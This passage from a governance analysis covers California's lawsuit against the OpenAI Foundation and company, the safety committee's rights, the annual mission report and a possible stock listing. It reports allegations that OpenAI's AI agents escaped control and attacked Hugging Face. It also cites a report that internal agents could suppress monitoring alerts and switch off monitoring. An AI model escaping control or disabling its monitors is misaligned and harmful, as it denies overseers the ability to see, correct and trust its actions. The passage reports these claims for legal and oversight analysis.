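California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the defendants broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that their testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance. The state did not claim breach of the memorandum, although it filed in the court that the memorandum names for disputes.

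In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it trains and experiments with models, while assuring the public that it tests them under strict control and constant oversight. The state also calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

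The complaint's introduction calls the two defendants together "OpenAI" and doesn't separate what the Foundation knew from what the company knew, a difference that could matter a great deal to the Foundation's defense. Accounts of the complaint by the Associated Press, CBS News and The Vanguard, a news site, don't mention the safety committee or the memorandum. The committee's role could still come up if the state asks who was supposed to provide the "constant oversight".

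The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. According to The Vanguard, which cites the cybersecurity publication CyberScoop, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office says the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg" and that it can't judge the full problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

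In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information. After the state sued, he said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to understand the problem and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. His response disputes the accusation of obstruction in general terms but doesn't explain what OpenAI gave the state or why it redacted the material.

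Only about seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit. Companies often answer large subpoenas in stages, and their lawyers are cautious when they expect a lawsuit, so a sparse first response doesn't prove obstruction. The response is also weak evidence of how the company treats the Foundation, which controls the company and isn't its opponent. But if managers gave the committee the same redacted material they gave the state, they would need a much better explanation.

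According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If this is right, managers could send the committee an incomplete list of incidents without knowing it. The committee should therefore ask how many incidents the company found and how it found each one.

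The state is asking for injunctions, restitution, profits from any practices the court finds unlawful, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. But courts can count misleading statements separately, and Johnson & Johnson owed California $302 million on that basis in a case about pelvic mesh implants. An injunction could matter more to the Foundation, because the state could propose an order that requires the company to report every loss of control to the safety committee within a day, a duty that the published documents don't include.

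The Foundation could also bring its own claim against the company in the case, for example to recover penalties it had to pay because managers misled the Foundation. That would also need votes from shared directors. No court had ruled on either of the state's claims as of 17 November, and the allegations remain unproven.

### The annual mission report

Outsiders can rarely enforce a charity's duties themselves. Musk sued partly as an early donor, and a jury rejected his case in May 2026 because he had waited too long, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Public documents are more useful to outsiders, and the first should be the company's annual report on its progress toward the mission.

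Not For Private Gain expected the first report under paragraph 17 around late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. The company doesn't appear to have published it, so its description of the safety committee's work isn't available yet. Paragraph 17 doesn't specify a date, and the company could argue that it needs time after the year ends to write the report. That argument is reasonable for a delay of a few weeks but weak for a long one, because the company has known about the requirement since it was formed.

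Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the committee delayed or halted models, what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, and what it did as each incident came to light. It also calls for figures on the committee's funding, staff and access to technology, so that readers can compare one year with the next. These requests are sensible, and figures would be particularly useful because a sentence such as "the committee receives regular briefings" could mean two briefings a year or fifty.

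The company writes the report, so Kolter should ask to see the passages about his committee before publication. If the report said the committee had received full information and he knew otherwise, he could correct it or tell the attorney general. If he said nothing, readers would reasonably assume he agreed.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 22 May 2026, according to SmartAsset. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company announced the filing on 8 June because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI has put off the listing until at least 2027. It said it first wanted to do things that would probably be easier as a private company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

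A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control or the memorandum, since neither depends on the company staying private. But companies usually rewrite their certificates of incorporation and shareholder agreements when they list, and some of the Foundation's rights would be more likely to survive this than others.

| Right or document | Who could change it | What California would hear |
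|---|---|---|
| Class N control | The company's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval; the Foundation could also give up the stock | At least 21 days' notice |
| The mission in the company's certificate | The company's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval | At least 21 days' notice |
| The safety committee's approval right | The Foundation and the company, by amending their contract | A prompt copy of the amendment, and arguably advance notice |
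| The services agreement | Presumably the Foundation and the company together | Nothing |
| The chair's observer rights in the memorandum | California and the Foundation | Its own consent would be necessary |

Investors may not like the approval right, because a committee they can't vote for could delay the company's most valuable product without publishing its reasons. Their bankers might suggest narrowing the right to a short list of catastrophic risks, or adding a deadline after which silence counts as approval. The two entities could agree to this without a stockholder vote. The memorandum would still require an "effective" approval right, so California could object if the new version wasn't effective.

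The Foundation's rights are most vulnerable before the company files publicly, because outsiders can't compare the old contract with the new one. SmartAsset explains that the registration statement must become public at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors. The approval contract and the services agreement should be among the contracts the company has to attach, although it may black out some terms that aren't material. Outsiders could then read at least the versions in force at the time.

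After a listing, the company would find it harder to change the Foundation's information rights quietly. A listed company must normally report a material amendment to an important contract within four business days. Investors can also sue if its registration statement is misleading. If that statement said the safety committee could block dangerous releases, but managers were denying the committee the test results it needed to decide, buyers of the shares might have a claim against the company and its directors, including all the shared directors still in office.
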